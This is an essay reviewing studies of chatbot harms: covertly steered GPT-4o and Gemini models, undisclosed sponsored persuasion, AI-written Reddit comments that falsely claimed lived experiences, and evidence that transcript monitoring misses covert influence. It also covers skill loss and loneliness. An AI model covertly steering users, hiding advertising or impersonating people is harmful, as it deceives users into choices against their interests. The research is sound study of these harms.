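In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some people chose a product to buy, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and the harmful options included a product that did not exist and a cheap one with an expensive subscription. Others decided how to respond to a problem, such as criticism at work, and the harmful options were to withdraw, vent or blame themselves.

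Participants rated the options, talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first version was meant to help the user. The second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular bad option, and the third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful purchase | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
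| Switched to a harmful way of coping | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the assistant helpful (purchases) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful (coping) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (purchases) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (coping) | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim, but the gap is large either way. The tactics made shoppers more suspicious without making the assistant more effective, so a company that wanted to steer customers without their noticing would do better not to use these tactics.

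Sabour and colleagues conclude from the helpfulness ratings that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. That goes a little too far, because a customer can find a salesman helpful and still know that he earns commission. The researchers did not ask participants directly whether they suspected a hidden motive, so the percentages who mentioned one are minimums for how many suspected it. Participants also had nothing to lose from their decisions.

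A much larger study from Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, and could then spend part of their bonus on that cause or product. A comparison group read cards that were also slanted towards one side, which is a harder test of the chatbot than comparing it with no persuasive material.

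In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it a covert goal but told it not to deceive anyone. Another language model judged that 30.3% of the first version's replies in the policy conversations contained manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's views on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more.

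These are correlations, but they suggest that searching transcripts for manipulative language is a poor way to find covert influence. Such a search would flag the first version more than three times as often as the second, though both changed opinions to a similar degree. Participants also rated the chatbot on qualities such as knowledge and objectivity, but those ratings do not measure whether they noticed an attempt to influence them or felt that it had worked.

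### Advertising inside answers

A chatbot can work a sponsor's product into its advice, whereas search engines put most advertisements in marked places that users can learn to skip. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose an e-book to receive. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

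| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books | Change in share keeping the book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
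| Chatbot told to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People choosing at random would have taken a sponsored book 20% of the time. Placement alone hardly changed that rate, but persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled it.

Each participant's score for spotting promoted books was the share of their guesses that were correct, and anyone who had noticed no bias got a zero. Most people scored zero. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and only 15% of those who talked to the subtle one. Those who did notice could usually name the right books. But the subtle chatbot was less effective for the advertiser. It raised the share of sponsored choices by 18 points compared with the search page, while the openly persuasive one raised it by 39.

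Labels did not help much. The 5.7-point drop could be due to chance, although a real reduction of up to about 12 points is within the margin of error. Although the researchers had warned this group in advance, its average score was only 35%. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but did not consider them when judging whether the chatbot was biased.

To measure influence without relying only on people's own reports, the researchers offered each participant a dollar in place of the book, then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. About a third kept the book the first time, whichever version they had used. After participants learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups, so roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book gave it up.

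This comes close to one of the practical tests for harm described earlier, whether users object once they know. Most did not object, but little was at stake with a free e-book, and people who had just heard several good reasons to read one may still have believed them. People might react differently if they learned that a sponsor had paid for their chatbot's advice about a pension.

Companies also have a reason not to label advertising. In a 179-person experiment reported in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a chatbot inserted personalised advertising into its answers. About half the participants noticed no advertising even when it was disclosed, and people who saw a product's name did not necessarily think of it as an advertisement. Participants found answers with undisclosed advertising more credible and helpful than the ordinary chatbot's. Disclosure made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and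 more intrusive. A company that compared the versions by user ratings would therefore choose to hide the advertising.

### The Reddit experiment

In all these studies, people knew that they were taking part in research and, in most cases, that they were dealing with an AI. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, without telling users about the AI or the research. People there post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

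According to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then published it after a delay of around 15 minutes. In one version, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content. The accounts published 1,783 comments in all, by The Decoder's count. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the forum's moderators told readers that some comments claimed to come from a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

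Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, and generic ones 17%. Comments from a model trained to imitate the forum's style earned one 9% of the time, compared with 3% for comments by people.

Awareness here is the reverse of what it was in the writing experiments. Someone who awards a delta is saying that a comment changed her mind, so she knew about the influence. But she mistakenly thought the comment came from a person, and she may have given weight to an experience that nobody had had.

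According to the team, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than a survey would be, because nobody asked users about it and the forum's rules prohibit members from publicly accusing each other of bad faith. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that Reddit's own systems caught 21 of the 34 accounts, although the order of events is unclear.

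The experiment became known because the researchers told the moderators about it. The two groups argued for more than a month, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, before the moderators informed the community in late April 2025. Members then objected strongly. Their situation resembles Nagel's example of the man whose friends ridicule him behind his back, since the members were angry about something that had not bothered them while it was happening.

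The main ethical objection was that the users had not consented. Alpert and Adams add that the team began personalising its replies without asking the ethics committee to approve the change, and that it falsely told the models that the users had agreed to take part. Another worry was that members would stop trusting the forum, which depends on people believing they are arguing with each other. The researchers replied that the question was important, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that people came to the forum to hear counter-arguments.

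The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal, according to Retraction Watch. Reddit threatened legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The team apologised, dropped its plans to publish the results and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

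The only remaining source is a short summary that no journal has reviewed. The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded 583 that posters or moderators later deleted. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, and deletion was equally common in each group, the personalised rate would be 18% × 478 / 1,061, or about 8%. That is still three times the human rate. But the AI replied only to posts that it could answer without recent news, while the human rate covers a wider range of posts. Some of the posters may also have been bots. And posters may award a delta for a clever argument without changing their minds for long.

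### Wrong answers that look right

A model can also mislead people without being told to persuade them. Medical advice is the most worrying case, because patients who could judge the answer would rarely need to ask. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed members of the public answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on a health website and some by an AI. Physicians had sorted the AI's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and were inclined to follow them. However, they were reading about other people's symptoms, and patients may notice when a description doesn't fit their own.

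Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot whether a symptom needs a doctor, and 70% of them follow its answer, right or wrong. If 2% of the answers are wrong, 140 people follow bad advice, and if 6% are wrong, 420 do. In both cases 7,000 people follow the chatbot's advice, and user satisfaction is probably about the same. The company would see no difference between the two versions of the chatbot unless it checked the answers or found out what happened to the patients.

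A biased AI can make people more biased even if they usually keep their own answers when it disagrees with them. In one of the experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the verdict of an AI that was biased in one direction. Each of the AI's errors was too small to notice on its own. Participants changed their answer only 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, but they made 300 such judgements, and working with the AI left them more biased than before.

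Training a model to persuade seems to make errors more common. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed political issues with 19 models. They also checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked largely by getting the models to use more information, and when they made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

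This may be because a model that has to produce many factual claims runs out of accurate ones, and a reader who meets a dozen specific claims in a few minutes cannot check them all. Similarly, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* that models arguing for election candidates in three countries relied on facts and evidence rather than psychological tricks, and that some of their claims were wrong. Neither result shows that the false claims persuaded people, since the true ones might have been enough, but a voter would still take in both.

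### Why people cannot tell afterwards

Researchers cannot reliably tell whether a chatbot changed people's minds by asking them, because people have to remember what they thought before, and that memory can change too. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants after the task what they had believed about social media before it. Because the researchers had assigned the assistants at random, the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same, but the assistants had shifted people's recollections by 0.14 standard deviations.

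The shift in current opinion was about 0.2 SD. If the two figures are comparable, asking people how far they had moved would have revealed only about 0.06 SD, less than a third of the real change. The psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman reported the same problem in 1973. In their study, school pupils who changed their minds about bussing for racial integration after a discussion with a persuasive fellow pupil remembered having held their new opinion all along.

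Several things could explain why a new opinion feels like one's own. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their attitude to fit what they have just written, or work out what they believe by looking at what they wrote. The suggested arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. In each case, people end up with reasons they can state and defend, and they have no cause to complain about a view they believe they reached by themselves.

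Randomised experiments can show that an assistant influenced a group without showing which people it influenced. Out of every 100 people whose assistant praised social media, 45 ended up in favour, and about 35 would have been in favour anyway. Nobody, including the people affected, can tell which ten or so the assistant persuaded, because all 45 hold their opinions sincerely. To trace a change in one person, researchers need a record of that person's opinion from before they used the assistant, as in the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Even then, the person might have changed their mind for other reasons.

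### Small effects and useful persuasion

A shift of 0.2 SD is small, and it came from an assistant built to be biased, in a task that required everyone to write about the chosen topic. Most of these experiments measured opinion within minutes. Williams-Ceci and colleagues do not know whether the shift they found lasts for weeks, or whether repeated use would increase it. It may well fade once people hear the other side from friends or the news.

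*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4 about issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but did not strengthen anyone's views, even when the researchers had told the model to do so. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which validating chatbots made people more extreme and more certain. Until someone explains the difference, it would be premature to assume that chatbots generally harden opinions.

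Small effects can matter when many people use the same model. Naaman points out that 20,000 voters in Pennsylvania could decide an American election. The biases of rival chatbots might partly cancel out across a population, but the biases of a single dominant chatbot would not.

Persuasion can also leave people better informed. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, published in *Science* in 2024, conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 20%, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The journal later issued an expression of concern after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers say a reanalysis gives results of similar size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced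 the effect in two independent experiments, so it is probably real.

Measuring only how much opinions change does not distinguish a person who gives up a conspiracy theory from one who adopts it. Researchers looking for harm must therefore check whether the new belief is true, which is much easier for a belief about a drug dose than for one about the death penalty. When a question has no correct answer, they can still check whether the influence was open. By that standard, a chatbot that tells people it will argue against their conspiracy theory is better than an email program that completes their sentences with arguments for fracking, even if the chatbot changes their opinions more.

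## Tests of what people can do after the AI is taken away

Some harms stay hidden while the user has the chatbot. A pupil who does her homework with ChatGPT may hand in good work all term, and what she hasn't learned matters only when she sits an exam without it. Until then she has no reason to complain, and when her marks arrive she may not connect them with the chatbot.

In most experiments on this problem, researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. The design relies on an old distinction between performance, which is how well people do a task with whatever help they have, and learning, which is what they can still do afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data now gathered on AI use show far more about the skills people already have than about whether they are forming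 new ones. Some researchers also ask people how much they think they learned and compare the answers with the test results.

### School mathematics

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Over one term, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions, which covered roughly 15% of the mathematics curriculum. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, and the pupils worked through practice problems and then sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The practice and exam scores both counted towards their grades.

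The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some pupils had their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window running GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, the same model instructed to give hints but never the full answer. Teachers had given it the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
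|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| With GPT Base | about 42% | about 27% |
| With GPT Tutor | about 65% | about 32% |

The GPT Base pupils did 17% worse on the exam. Because scores were low, that is a difference of about five marks out of 100, or 0.19 SD.

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that pupils simply copied GPT Base's answers. The message they sent it most often was some form of "What is the answer?" GPT-4 got only about half of the practice problems right, and its mistakes lowered practice scores. But when it had used a wrong method on a practice problem, pupils did no worse than usual on the matching exam problem. If they had studied its solutions, they should have learned some of the wrong methods.

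After each exam, pupils rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Pupils who had used GPT Base rated themselves no lower than the textbook group did. GPT Tutor users thought they had done better than the textbook group, but they had not. Both AI groups would also have given up more exam time than the textbook group in exchange for AI help, so they would probably have asked for the chatbot back rather than complained about it.

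The pupils had just sat the exam and knew how hard they had found it, but they could not know how they would have done after practising with the textbook.

The exam came straight after the practice, so the result shows that pupils learned less from a practice session. It does not show lasting damage, and a pupil who lost five marks this way could perhaps recover them with another set of problems.

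### Programmers learning a new library

Professional programmers were more aware of what they had missed. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks in Trio, a Python library none had used before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution on request.

On a quiz without AI, the assistant's users averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The AI users did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. A typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, compared with one error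 for a typical AI user.

Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant. Four people had it write everything. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others repeatedly asked it to find or check their mistakes. They took 31 minutes and averaged 24%. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the high scorers may have asked better questions because they were already good programmers.

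The AI users rated their own learning lower than the others rated theirs, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding, so they sensed at least part of the loss. The loss was almost four times as large as the Turkish pupils' loss, which would have made it easier to notice, and professionals may be better judges of what they don't know. They also gave these answers after a quiz that had shown them the gaps, which they would not have had at work.

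### Giving up sooner

People who have practised less can be expected to do worse. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on whether they also stop trying. In two of them, American adults solved fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the correct solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the result. After about ten minutes, the sidebar disappeared without warning and participants saw three more problems, any of which they could skip. The third experiment used questions on reading passages instead.

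| | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (307 people) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The researchers point out a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but anyone with the AI could solve that many by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the weak solvers who remained were mainly in the AI group. In the second experiment, they instead based exclusions on a test taken before the practice. The gap between the groups in problems solved shrank from 16 points to 6, and the gap in problems skipped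 became small enough to be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues think the average hides a difference between kinds of user. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. These people later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because people chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who had the sidebar but said they never used it solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Leaving the sidebar unused would not have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had scored similarly on three easy problems beforehand. The same may be true of those who asked for hints.

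Participants also earned the same fee regardless of how well they did, so skipping did not reduce their pay. A pupil who is being graded might give up less easily.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels like more effort than before. If they are right, users would be unlikely to recognise the effect, because they would notice only that a task such as solving fractions felt tedious.

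### Trials in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result at Middlebury College in the United States. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use any AI tool, and 68% of those students did. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

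Students without access to AI scored 56.3% on the first test and 49.5% on the second. Those with access scored 6.7 points higher on the first and 5.1 points higher on the second, a gain of 0.27 SD each time. Students with access were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, which may explain part of that gain. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of it.

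How students used the AI seems to have mattered here too. About a third of the users had it do the work for them. Their essays were 0.54 SD better on the first test, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote alone. Students who used it mainly for explanations were still 0.29 SD ahead on the second test, although that estimate is uncertain. The students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing from access to AI.

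The setting helps explain why these students did better than the Turkish pupils. They sat in a supervised room with little else to do, and when AI saved them time on drafting, they spent more time reading. Contractor and Reyes warn that students with ordinary coursework often use AI to finish sooner. Those students may learn less overall, even if they learn more per minute.

They also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 SD, so AI does not generally harm learning. The losses tended to come from experiments in which the AI could do the practice for the learner, and many of the gains came from tools that teachers or researchers had set up as tutors.

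GPT Tutor, one such design, removed the loss that GPT Base had caused. Its users more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on the exam than pupils with textbooks. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Learning gains were 17% for those who had help written by ChatGPT and 1.85% for those who had no help. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, physics students at Harvard learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor as from their usual class, and in less time, in a trial with fewer than 200 students.

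The Turkish pupils did not seem to resent a chatbot that withheld answers, as a company might worry its users would. Those with GPT Tutor valued their practice more highly than the other groups did, and sent it more messages than pupils sent GPT Base. But their laptops blocked every other website, whereas a pupil at home who gets a hint can open a second chatbot and ask for the answer.

### Believed and measured speed

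Even experienced professionals can misjudge how AI affects their work. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. As Contractor and Reyes recount, the developers expected AI tools to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by about 20%. The tasks had actually taken them 19% longer with AI than without it.

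An employer who only asked the developers would have concluded that the tools were a success. But the slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR wrote in early 2026 that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up by then, but that it could no longer measure the effect reliably because many of them did not want to do tasks without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI also used it anyway. As this reluctance grows, researchers will find it harder to run such experiments, and the people who agree to take part may be those who depend on AI the least.

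People do not always overrate AI's benefits. After the second test at Middlebury, students who had been given AI access guessed that it had added 3.8 points to their scores, close to the measured 5.1. Students without access guessed that it would have added 25.2. Experience with the tool seems to have made students' estimates more realistic, at least on average. Yet on the day itself, students with AI access had rated their knowledge of the topic no higher than the others did, even though they scored better.

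### Skills that people already had

The experiments on learning do not show what happens to people who have mastered a skill and then hand part of it to a machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who perform colonoscopies to find growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Contractor and Reyes describe the results as consistent with the doctors losing skill after using AI routinely.

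Because the study was observational, unaided doctors could have looked worse for other reasons, such as changes over the same period in the mix of patients, the doctors' workload, or the choice of which examinations to do without AI. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the experiments above, but it is still a reason to run a trial.

If the loss is real, though, complaints would be a poor way to find it. Neither the doctor nor the patient knows about a growth the doctor missed. The patient may learn of it years later, when nobody can easily tell whether AI had anything to do with it.

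### Losses that appear months later

The table shows how soon researchers tested people without AI. A minus sign means that people who had used AI did worse or, for Middlebury, that people who had been free to use it did worse.

| | Time with AI | Test without AI | Effect | Did people sense it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish pupils with GPT Base | Four sessions in a term | Same session | −0.19 SD | No |
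| Programmers | Up to 35 minutes | Straight afterwards | −0.74 SD | Partly |
| Adults solving fractions (second experiment) | About 10 minutes | Straight afterwards | −0.19 SD | Not reported |
| Middlebury students | Up to 35 minutes | A week later | +0.27 SD | Roughly |

The longest gap between using the AI and being tested is a week. Contractor and Reyes know of only two other experiments that measured how much people retained, one after 24 hours and one after a week, and both found gains. So the trials that found losses cannot show whether the losses last. The losses might fade as soon as a teacher sets some work in class, or they might build up, as Liu and colleagues fear. A pupil who fell behind by 0.02 SD a month would not notice it in any one month, but after twenty months she would be 0.4 SD behind, about twice the loss in the Turkish classrooms.

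Evidence over longer periods is observational. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The site enforces no limit on AI use, but some users also enter international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao's results fit the idea that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside their own practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising, even though both groups can produce the same work on the website. But users chose how to practise, and those who leave the work to AI may have been less committed from the start.

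A student who notices months later that her skills are weaker is unlikely to blame the chatbot. She remembers that it helped with her homework, and her marks at the time were good. Other possible explanations include a new teacher, a difficult winter or a harder syllabus. If her classmates used the same chatbot, their skills may have weakened too, so comparing herself with them won't show her the loss. Poor algebra marks are too common to make anyone look for a cause, unlike the rare cancers that exposed the harm done by the drug DES.

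She also discovers the gap when she doesn't have the chatbot, so the problem seems to be its absence, and the natural response is to use it more.

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to learn with or without AI and then followed them for years, though trials of loneliness and emotional dependence have lasted weeks. Researchers also don't know how children who have had a chatbot since they learned to read will turn out, or how quickly professionals regain a skill once they start practising again.

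### If the tool stays available

Losing a skill does not always harm someone who can always use the tool. Few adults regret that they cannot work out a square root by hand. Bastani and colleagues discuss the comparison with calculators, but argue that chatbots replace a much wider range of thinking and are often wrong. The point about errors is much weaker now, because GPT-4 got half of their practice problems wrong, while current models rarely get school mathematics wrong. In the experiments on persistence, the assistant had the right answers from the start, and people still did worse after it was taken away.

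The calculator argument works well for a self-contained skill with a dependable substitute. A programmer who needs Trio for one afternoon loses nothing by not understanding it. The argument works less well if the person must later manage alone, like a pupil in an exam or a doctor when the software stops working. It also fails for skills that people need in order to learn others. Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions, which pupils need before they can follow algebra.

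Checking the AI's work is a harder case. Shen and Tamkin worry that programmers who learn with AI will be worst at finding faults, the skill they need most if their job becomes supervising AI-written code. Better models make fewer mistakes, which reduces the need for checking, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. And if people give up sooner on anything they have to do unaided, no particular tool replaces that lost persistence.

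Whether a loss is a harm can also depend on rules set by other people. If Turkey's university entrance exam allowed chatbots, a pupil who had relied on GPT Base would lose few marks. But if she had wanted to understand the mathematics, she would still have lost something, and she might not learn that from her marks.

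## Trials of chatbot use lasting weeks

Researchers can test what someone has learned from a chatbot right after a one-hour session. Loneliness changes more slowly, and a person's mood just after a friendly chat is a poor guide to how their month has gone. Several teams have therefore asked people to talk to a chatbot every day for weeks. Some also asked participants how they liked the conversations or whether they had helped. Researchers can compare these answers, which are roughly what users would have told a company, with what happened to the participants.

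### Pleasant conversations, lonelier people

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, put the sample at 12,365 people. Participants could use ChatGPT, Mistral's Le Chat or any other tool, and could talk as briefly as they liked about their day, their feelings or their worries. The researchers never saw the conversations.

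Before the trial, the analysis plan *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026) set out opposing predictions. Talking to a responsive chatbot might help people sort out their worries, and people who coped better might see more of their friends. Alternatively, the conversations might keep people focused on their problems and replace human company.

The results matched the more pessimistic predictions. Unlike Tom, people in the chatbot group felt worse on average. By the end of the month, they reported more loneliness, less satisfaction with life and more depressed feelings than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often. A count of the past week's dinners depends less on a passing mood than a rating of loneliness does, so the dinner result makes it less likely that the chatbot group merely answered more gloomily.

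They nonetheless found the conversations pleasant and rated them higher on average than the control group did, according to Osmonbekov. On the trial's *Questionnaire*, people who had used AI in the previous four weeks rated any personal conversations with it from 0 (very unpleasant) to 10 (very pleasant). Osmonbekov also writes that participants thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human, but the *Questionnaire* has no question about that.

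People in the control group presumably had most of their ChatGPT conversations by choice. Some may have used it only when they felt terrible, and their ratings may reflect that. The difference in enjoyment is therefore weaker evidence than the randomised comparison of loneliness.

These are also averages, so the participants who enjoyed the conversations most may not be the ones who became lonelier. But a company that looked only at the ratings would have had no reason to worry.

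### How small an effect the trial could find

The researchers planned for 10,000 people and expected about 8,000 to finish. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, the smallest effect that a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 4,000 people in each group, the minimum detectable effect is 0.06 SD, the figure in the plan. If answers to a loneliness question scored from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, 0.06 SD is 0.15 of a point. Nobody would notice a change that small in themselves, but among a million users it would raise the number who are severely lonely, as defined earlier, from about 23,000 to about 26,000. The French effects may well be larger than this minimum, but a sample this large can show a statistically clear effect that is far too small for anyone to feel.

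The main analysis compares everyone in the two groups, including people in the chatbot group who ignored the instruction. If only half of them followed it and nobody in the control group did the same, the effect on those who talked to the AI would be about twice the average effect across the chatbot group. Fréget and colleagues report that the instruction substantially raised social and emotional use of AI, though they had to rely on participants' own accounts of how many days they had talked to it.

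Dropouts can distort a trial like this. If participants who hated the conversations left early, the remaining ratings would be too favorable. In a pilot with 1,000 people, dropout was unrelated to which group people were in. For the main trial, the researchers planned a check in case the groups differed. If 84% of the control group but only 80% of the chatbot group answered the final survey, for example, they would leave out about 5% of the control group's answers and run the analysis twice, once without the loneliest people and once without the least lonely, to see whether the result held both times.

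It is unclear whether the AI or the daily reflection was responsible. Fréget told Fortune that an AI conversation may in some cases "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". Writing in a notebook might do that too, and the control group was not asked to keep a diary of its worries. The distinction matters a great deal to a company trying to redesign the product, but hardly at all to someone deciding whether to talk to a chatbot about their problems every evening, since they would get both the AI and the reflection.

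### Better mood without less loneliness

A Canadian trial did include a diary group. Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues recruited 296 first-semester students, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). For two weeks, some students chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, some texted another first-year student picked at random, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

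Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. But by day 15, chatting with Sam had reduced their loneliness no more than writing in the journal had. Only the students who texted another person had become less lonely.

Sam's replies contained more signs of understanding and care than the human partners' messages. Li suspects that students benefited from looking after someone in return, which they did more often with a person. 404 Media reports that students sent eight to ten messages a day in both kinds of chat, so effort alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

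Metko, who summarised the study for the newsletter BrainPost, notes that the paired students met in person at the start. Each therefore gained an acquaintance on campus, which may have mattered more than the texting. The study is still a fair test of a cheap programme that a university could run, but a weaker test of whether people need a human at the other end of a text conversation.

After the study, students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by those with Sam and then those with the journal. Their choices partly reflected what had helped, since they stuck most with the activity that had reduced their loneliness. But they also stuck with Sam more than with the journal, perhaps because Sam had cheered them up, even though the two had done equally little for loneliness. A company that judged Sam by how many students came back would have considered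 it a modest success.

The researchers say the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. It also could not have ruled out a small effect. With about 100 students in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, more than six times the minimum in the French plan.

### Benefits that users believed in

Replika is a well-known companion app whose users often describe it as a friend or partner. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either chatted with Replika or played word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Guingrich checked daily screenshots to make sure they did. The 155 people who finished did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week, so the evidence that people followed instructions is much firmer than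 in the French trial.

The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with 18 questions about matters such as belonging to a community. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week (1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46) and after two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. This temporary difference is hard to interpret, because a stronger wish for company might lead someone to seek out other people, or it might mean that Replika had left a need unmet.

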